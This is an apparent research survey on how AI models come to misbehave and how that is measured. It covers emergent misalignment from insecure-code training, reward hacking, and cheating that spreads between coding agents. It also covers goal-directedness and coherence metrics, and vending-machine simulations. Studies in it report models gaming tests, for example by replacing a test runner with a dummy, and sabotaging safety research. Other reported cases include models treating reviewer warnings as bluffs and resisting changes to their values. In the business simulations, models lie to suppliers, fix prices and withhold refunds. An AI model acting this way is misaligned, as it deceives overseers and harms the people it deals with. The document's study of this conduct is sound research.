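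Training GPT-4o on insecure code also produced misalignment that a developer who asked only standard questions would have missed. When ordinary helpful conversations made up at least 10% of the training examples, the model gave misaligned answers to those questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when 90% of the examples were insecure code, telling the model to format its answers as a Python string raised the rate to 25%. Training on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones didn't remove the problem.

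### Describing the hack as permitted

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat during reinforcement learning can also spoil a model's conduct, in a less artificial way than training on bad examples does. They gave models information about ways to trick the automatic tests on programming tasks, such as ending the program before any test could fail, and then trained them on tasks where the tricks worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

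Anthropic then used *inoculation prompting*, adding a line to the models' training instructions that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but the wider misconduct mostly didn't appear. One explanation is that when a model learns to do something it treats as wrong, it becomes more likely to do other wrong things. If the instructions permit the hack, the model can learn it without becoming more prone to other misconduct.

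Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that no correct program could pass them. They repeated the training five times for each set of instructions. Models that learned to hack without the inoculating line became more misaligned. Models trained with the line also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to. Both groups had the same problems, training algorithm and rewards, and both could carry out the hacks. A difference in skill is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although models that learn the same hacks may still differ in general ability.

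The researchers also tried to make the model favour hacking before RL began by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Its answers then favoured hacking, even when someone argued against it. Yet after RL its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents or the inoculating line. The model's answers about hacking were therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would affect it.

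Other attempts have had mixed results. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported experiments on four open-weight models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. As a control, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed. Models trained with the loopholes open often learned to hack, but their wider misconduct varied greatly between tests. One model framed a human colleague for breaking financial rules in 65% of trials, but misbehaved in 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on the other tests. Inoculation had no clear benefit, and the highest rates of misconduct on two of the tests came from models given inoculating instructions.

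In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wider range of tasks and let them discover the hacks for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, both models scored about zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. The researchers then tried to provoke wider misconduct by telling the models during training that hacking was evil. The models soon went back to hacking but still showed no wider misconduct. Both models do become misaligned when fine-tuned on bad answers.

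Byrnes expects RL to make systems ruthless, but in this experiment RL rewarded cheating thousands of times and the models did not become ruthless. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and only a slight preference for using them. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried the first trick they thought of and then gave up. The researchers attribute some of this to limited ability, because a general drive to seek reward would have earned more reward. A more capable model might acquire that drive from the same training, so the experiment is only weak evidence against Byrnes's prediction about ASI.

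Inoculation doesn't remove what a model has learned, either. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models inoculated against the effects of insecure code behave well by default, but that an instruction such as "You are evil" easily brings the misconduct back. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, even some with the opposite meaning, could also do this if they resembled the inoculating line. The misconduct was less frequent when the model had learned from its own answers or from examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how developers train their leading models.

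### How cheating spreads among teammates

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed what models saw of each other's work without changing their training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

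Agents running on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In that experiment, the teammates' choices determined what was in the file, so some problems may have led to both the first cheat and the later ones by making cheating easier. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with planted files. With one accepted cheat in the file, 96% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when there was none. Among gpt-4.1 agents, 86% cheated with an accepted cheat in the file and 9% without one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. The 44% is probably so high because of a sentence saying that code would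 be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, without seeing any cheat.

The models were the same throughout, but an agent that sees a cheat also learns how to cheat, which accounts for part of the effect. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author or label, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. The cleanest comparison therefore shows every agent the same cheat and changes only what the file says about it. A single line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. Those agents had the same model and saw the same method, so the difference must come from how they responded to the approval.

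That response has at least two possible explanations. The agents may have taken the label as a sign of what the team permits, and followed that norm instead of the written rule. Or they may have wanted to pass all along and taken the label as evidence that cheating would work, like the shop agent that counts only detected harm. Neither explains all the results. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat also cheated. They had little reason to think that the team approved or that the cheat would succeed. Some of them may just have been imitating the code in front of them.

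The effect was strong but mostly confined to the original conversation. When agents got a new problem and an empty file in that conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the file showed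 the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it plainly understood the situation. With no failures in 84 tries, we can be fairly confident that its true rate of copying in this setting is below about 3.5%. Claude models aren't always more resistant, though. Vaid points out that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The paper also found that agents built on small models could induce hacking in stronger ones, so a capable agent's conduct can depend on the agents it works with, even much weaker ones.

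Passing a faulty test breaks a rule but doesn't obviously hurt anyone. These agents were willing to ignore a norm, but that doesn't show they would have harmed a person for the same reward.

### What is the model after?

Even when we know exactly how a model behaves, its aim may be unclear. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives an example from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model has to output a number, and a hint about how the answer will be graded favors an odd number, contrary to the instructions. The researchers counted how often the model followed the hint at an early and a late stage of RL aimed at capabilities, and in the version that OpenAI released.

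The late version followed the hint most often. It followed hints that mentioned a reward, a score or a grade, but not hints that mentioned a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just picking up on an obvious clue. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that this would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it. When the instructions warned that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded in that reasoning that the warning was a bluff. When the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the late version still worked it out and used it.

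Ability didn't stay the same here, since the early version might not have been able to decode that hint. But the late version understood what the developers wanted, so a lack of skill can't explain why it sometimes ignored a plain instruction.

One reading is that the model seeks only reward in the task at hand. That would be fairly reassuring, because such a model has no reason to plan beyond the task. Another reading is that it has some longer-term aim and seeks reward because doing well in training helps it keep that aim. One of the researchers argues that "we can't tell what it is". Testers would normally try to tell the two apart by giving the model a chance to be honest about its aims. This model responded to almost any such test with long reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think, and that reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

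A commenter objected that a model with a hidden plan would be foolish to grab such an obvious reward, because developers would notice and retrain it. The commenter therefore took the model's openness as evidence that it had no such plan. The researcher replied that the model had not yet had any training that penalised looking bad, and that it might correctly judge that developers wouldn't do expensive retraining over a toy example. The commenter's argument is stronger for a model that expects to lose its aims if it is caught, and nobody has established that this model expected that.

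They also disagreed about what later safety training had achieved. The released o3 followed the hint less often. The commenter thought this was mostly for the right reasons, while the researcher thought the model had partly learned to recognise tests. If it had, it would behave better in tests without its aims changing, much as the ruthless shop agent trades honestly under close supervision.

The two readings predict similar behaviour at this level of ability. The researcher doubts that the model could have pursued a hidden long-term goal coherently, because it couldn't carry out long projects. A far more capable model might be able to, and the two aims would then lead to very different actions. The same uncertainty applies to inoculation and the other methods in these experiments. They made some models behave better at roughly fixed ability, but that restraint, like the strong planner's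 honesty, might disappear if the model searched better.

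## Measuring goal pursuit and consistency apart from ability

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at building, or it may not be using the skill it has. We can't tell which from the tower, just as we can't tell from honest trading alone whether a shop agent is a weak planner or a restrained one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a score that corrects for ability. They define *goal-directedness* as how far a model uses the abilities it has to achieve a given goal:

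goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (attainable score − random score).

The random score is what the model would get by acting at random, and the attainable score is what it would get by using its abilities fully. A model scores 1 if it uses its abilities fully and 0 if it does no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, which are 5, 5, 8 and 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 14 cm on average. A model that measures well enough to identify the two tallest blocks every time could always reach 18 cm. If it picks them only two times in three, and otherwise puts a 5 cm block with the 10 cm one, its towers average 17 cm. Its score is

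(17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75.

A model that is worse at measuring might build towers averaging only 17 cm even if it did its best. It would then score 1 for the same towers.

### Block towers

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. A model that measures a 9 cm block and a 10 cm block once each will get their order wrong about 23% of the time. If it measures each block nine times and averages the readings, that falls to about 1%.

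To work out the attainable score, the researchers first had each model only estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the blocks that seemed tallest. In another task, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task added stacking, during which one move in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the model. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

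Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, although no task involved more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at stacking blocks when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan.

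The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score seems to reflect a fairly stable trait. Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could have achieved.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, not any goals the models had acquired in training.

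The models are also old. The researchers tried models that reason at length before answering, but these were hard to test because they kept inventing the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents, most of which reason at length.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their main target is an earlier definition, under which a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it optimises for some goal. They imagine a stone in a maze that contains cheese. The stone can't move, so its best possible attempt to get the cheese is no better than random behaviour. They accept that the measure based on abilities might handle such cases. The stone's actual, random and attainable scores are all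 equal, so the formula gives 0/0 and the stone gets no score, which seems sensible.

Their objection about how to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese may want that particular piece, or any cheese, or anything yellow, or just to stop being hungry. We could rule out some of these by putting a yellow block in the maze, but we could always think of a more detailed goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far.

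Safety rarely requires a complete description of a system's goal, so this matters less than it might seem. Nobody is harmed if the mouse prefers one cheese to another. For the shop agent, we mainly need to know whether it gives weight to harm that nobody detects. A tester can check this by giving it chances to cheat unseen.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to identify a system's goals from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can store the same goal in many different ways. But the same method might still work on a network's activity while it performs a task.

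In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through a grid one square at a time until it reached a goal square. They also trained *probes*, small programs that estimate what information a model holds from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with up to about 75% of the squares correct. On average, they placed the goal less than two squares from its true position.

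When the model made a move that was wrong on the real grid, the researchers checked whether it would have been right on the recovered map. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right. Many of the model's errors could therefore come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Some of those matches must be chance, though. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so even an inaccurate map will make many moves look right. Across all moves, the real grid fitted the model's choices slightly better than the recovered map did (about 87% compared with 82.5%). When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer of the network, the model's moves didn't change as they would have if it had been using that map. The researchers leave open whether the map guides the model.

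Their most interesting result came from behaviour alone. In one version of the task, the model had to collect a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys usually help. If so, it had a small aim that the prompt didn't give it. This would be hard to detect by measuring only how often the model reached the goal square, because it still did so in 98.9% of the runs with the door removed.

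### Steady and scattered errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail in this steady way, or are a "hot mess" whose failures don't serve any goal. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

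Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how widely the answers are spread around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Two hypothetical shop agents are supposed to charge $10 for a lamp. Agent A charges about 60 cents too much nearly every time. Agent B charges only 20 cents too much on average, but its prices vary a lot from sale to sale.

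| | Average overcharge | Typical spread | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $0.60 | $0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | $0.20 | $0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.9 |

Agents A and B have the same error but need different remedies. If agent B set each price by averaging nine independent attempts, its variance would fall to 0.04 and its error to 0.08. The same averaging would only cut agent A's error from 0.40 to about 0.36. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging reduced variance in this way for OpenAI's o4-mini. They add that averaging is often impractical when an AI acts in the world, because many actions can't be undone.

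They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Their main finding is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had higher error-incoherence. In an extreme example the researchers picked out, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

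*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the link between length and error-incoherence. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more no matter who was answering, and we would learn little about the models by comparing them with shorter ones. The link would still hold, but its cause would be less clear.

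Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less scattered on easy questions and slightly more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The Llama 3 models didn't show the increase on hard general-knowledge questions. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks did this better, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

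RobertM disputes this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so a model that is almost never wrong can still have a very high score. Suppose a model fails a task with probability p, and we count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. The error is p, the bias squared is p², and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p. If the model's failure rate falls from 60% to 5%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.95, which makes it look much less coherent even though it has become much more reliable.

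One of the researchers replied in the comments on that post that they were asking only what the remaining errors look like. If a powerful model still fails sometimes, scattered failures are better than failures that all serve the same unwanted goal. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it means that a rising score doesn't show that a model is getting worse at pursuing goals. The arithmetic doesn't explain the result for reasoning length, however, because models failed more often on the questions they reasoned about for longest, which would lower the score on a single pass-or-fail task.

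RobertM also points out that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability. The small networks that strayed from the right path did so because they couldn't follow it, not because they were pursuing a different goal. Similarly, agent A may overcharge because its goal is to make more money, or because it has an old price list.

The researchers accepted some of the criticism. One said the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. They revised their blog post but still think measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments are.

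Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the biggest limit on what their experiments show about ruthlessness. Their tasks had correct answers, so they don't think the models were aiming at badly chosen targets. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will get closer to the wrong target each time. The researchers worry that this steady error would come to dominate as other errors shrink. For example, better planning makes the shop agent that counts only detected harm cheat more reliably. Byrnes worries about this kind of mistake in the reward, which the experiments didn't test.

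### A survey of worms, people and companies

Hägele and colleagues also report a small survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023. Four people drew up lists of AI models, living creatures, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell either group what he expected to find. The entries that the first group considered more intelligent tended to be considered less coherent by the second. This held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations.

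Only 11 people did the ranking, so the survey is evidence about impressions more than about minds. Its question about coherence also combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. An entity can rate low on the first and high on the second. For example, a person with a family, a career and a hobby is harder to describe by one goal than a worm is, but may be good at pursuing all three.

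One commenter on RobertM's post agreed with most of the rankings but didn't find them reassuring. Even if a worm is more coherent than a human, a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living near worms than near humans, because a more capable being can waste some of its effort and still overpower a less capable one.

### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found what looks like the opposite trend. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

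They then looked for cycles of preference, like that of the agent that kept paying to swap drinks. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. A single scale of values also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

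Both findings can be true because they are about different kinds of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers to short questions and combined repeated answers, which smooths out random variation. Hägele and colleagues measured that variation and found most of it in long tasks. A shop agent with a fixed w would rank any two plans the same way every time if someone told it each plan's profit and harm. If it had to predict the profit and harm itself through a long chain of reasoning, it might choose a different plan each day even though its preferences hadn't changed.

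Newer studies differ on how stable the preferences are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the pairwise questions with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. A single ranking predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing. But the study also reports a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behavior.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that we should test whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases, and tests this by varying the details of the statements. Larger models didn't consistently do better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. The study concludes that reasoning affects coherence more than size does.

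Some of the remaining inconsistencies may come from a model switching between several rankings rather than from noise. A model with one underlying ranking and random errors should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time if it prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this pattern in the moral choices of GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the grid experiment, and argues that noise doesn't explain all of them. If the model does switch between rankings, a single scale of values could fit most of its choices but fail to predict the ones it makes using a different ranking.

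Even perfectly consistent preferences can be good or bad. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability simply made models more ruthless. But some capable models didn't follow this trend, and larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Models' stated preferences don't always match their behaviour, so these answers to hypothetical questions may not predict what a model would do.

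### Ruthless and restrained agents on the same scales

None of these scores measures ruthlessness. A fully goal-directed system may have a kind goal, such as getting medicine to as many patients as possible, and an inconsistent system can still do serious harm.

The goal-directedness score can even make a restrained agent look like a failure. Suppose someone tells the shop agent to make as much profit as it can, and it has only the honest plan, worth 100, and the cheating plan, worth 130. A random choice earns 115 on average. The strong planner at w = 1 trades honestly, so its score is

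(100 − 115) / (130 − 115) = −1,

while the ruthless agent at w = 0 scores 1. If the instruction is to maximise profit minus harm instead, honest trading is worth 100 and cheating is worth 90. The scores are then reversed, with 1 for the restrained agent and −1 for the ruthless one. The agents haven't changed, only the goal that the tester used to score them. Everitt and colleagues recognise that ethical conduct often requires only partial pursuit of a goal, and give the example of making money without committing fraud.

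Error-incoherence can also mislead. Suppose an agent cheats in one month out of ten, at random. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, but it still does 40 units of harm each time. Now suppose a ruthless agent is unwatched in one month out of ten and cheats only then. A tester who doesn't record when the agent was supervised will also measure 0.9, and may attribute the cheating to confusion. Once the tester separates the two kinds of month, the scatter disappears, because the agent always cheats when unwatched and never does otherwise. One of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* said that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome we don't want, but this is true only if the tester measures the right outcome in the right conditions.

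*Just Do It!?* (2025) comes closer to measuring disregard for others. It tests computer-use agents for "blind goal-directedness", its term for a tendency to pursue a task whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible. The models showed this tendency in 80.8% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%, and completed the task in 38.9%. But an agent may continue because it hasn't noticed the danger, and attempting an impossible task may not hurt anyone. To count as ruthless, an agent would have to understand the harm, be able to avoid it, and go ahead anyway to gain something.

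## AI agents running businesses, in simulation and in practice

An AI agent that runs a business gets many chances to profit by treating people badly, as the shop agent did with its cheating plan. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI models in charge of businesses and studies what they do, has built a simulation of such a business called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets the prices. It also pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The model is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

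Some suppliers try to exploit the model, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can undercut each other, trade or make deals, but Andon Labs scores each separately.

Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, explains in *Vending-Bench* that the company designed the test to see whether models could keep making sensible decisions over a long period, not to study misconduct. The company became interested in misconduct when Claude Opus 4.6 began doing things that he considered wrong or even illegal.

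### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished the simulated year with an average of $8,018. The previous best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had averaged $5,478. The magazine Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and took advantage of a rival's desperate situation. The model also offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and kept the money. Its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged $10,937 and behaved similarly.

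Opus 4.8 followed in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still fixed prices, though less often, and that the researchers found none of the earlier models' lying or power-seeking. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. In one run, it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". It could have avoided all of these mistakes without being dishonest, so they don't show that honesty reduced its earnings.

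Claude Fable 5, released in June, went back to lying. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. Fable 5 still earned less than Opus 4.7. In five arena runs, it was the only model that proposed price-fixing, and finished behind Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

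Andon Labs also ran the models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The gap suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to forming cartels, but two models with the same tendency would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even allowing for this, it wrote coordination emails at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

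Opus 5 averaged $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this figure to competitive play, but Andon Labs lists it as the result for a model running its vending machine alone. It isn't clearly a record, because it is only $245 above the figure for Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 on the Opus 5 figure. The leaderboard lists its averages as based on five runs, but a later Andon Labs post gives six runs for the same Opus 5 figure.

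In the arena, Opus 5 invented supplier quotes and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over six arena runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Opus 5 once decided it could ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. It could also email management, but always got the same automatic reply, that its report "may or may not be acted upon".

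The next Opus model avoided some of this misconduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

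Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model correctly identified the situation as a test and recalled the paper describing it. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and bargained weakly.

### Does misconduct pay?

The table gives each model's average balance from running a machine alone and its conduct in either version of the test. "Outside the top ten" refers to the September 2026 leaderboard, where the tenth model had $7,343.

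| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and customers, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied about refunds, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten | Lied to a supplier, proposed cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, broke truces, fixed prices |
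| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refused to collude |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |

Profit and misconduct rise and fall together across Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but Fable 5 misbehaved more than Opus 4.8 and still did badly. GPT-6 Astra is a stronger exception, since it earned the most and never lied. In the arena, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, according to a summary by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). So a model doesn't have to be ruthless to do well at this business, though a particular model may still gain by lying.

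Lying to suppliers can be much more profitable than refusing refunds. Paying as much in refunds as GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost Opus 5 about $108 a game. The models in Andon Labs' September arena games finished with about $7,900 to $10,500, so refusing refunds would add only a little over 1% to a balance of that size. The false price that Opus 5.5 quoted saved it 35 cents on each soda, about a quarter of the cost, although an honest request for a discount might have saved some of that.

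Training could also make profit and misconduct fall together without either causing the other. Petersson says Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.8 described removing a part of its training that was meant to teach business skills. If that part had also rewarded hard bargaining by any means, removing it would have made the model both less dishonest and worse at business. Another possible explanation for the lower profit is that the model may have forgotten more about its business. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 earned much more when set to reason less. At the highest reasoning setting, it filled its context window faster and had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

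Researchers could measure how much a model gains from misconduct by running it many times and blocking its false statements and price-fixing emails in half of the runs. That would be expensive, since one simulated year costs $476 in fees for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra.

### The instruction, the model and the simulation

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an article on a fan site, says the model's only instruction was to "do whatever it takes" to end the year with as much money in the bank as possible. The prompt that Andon Labs publishes for the benchmark is longer. It tells the model that its "primary goal is to maximize profits" and that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance, and it includes practical details such as an email address and a storage space.

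Either wording encourages a model to behave like the shop agent at w = 0, so a model that does so might be following instructions rather than showing how it would act without them. But Andon Labs gives this task to every model it compares, so the prompt can't explain why Opus 5.5 lied and GPT-6 Astra didn't. Petersson also points out that nobody asks the models to collude or commit fraud. Such behaviour is profitable in the simulation, as it sometimes is in the real world.

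Explicitly prohibiting misconduct might greatly reduce it. TechRepublic describes another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI models manage other AIs. Telling the managers not to use coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. If the same were true of the vending models, developers could prevent much of this misconduct by stating the rules, though they would still have to think of every rule that mattered.

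The models' own dispositions are the most obvious explanation for the differences between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, refused to collude, reasoning that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Opus 4.8 once refused because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Another time, it wondered whether anyone would report it, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and went ahead. Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 declined mostly out of fear of the consequences. If so, it resembles the shop agent that counts only detected harm, although a model's written reasoning may not be what determines its choice.

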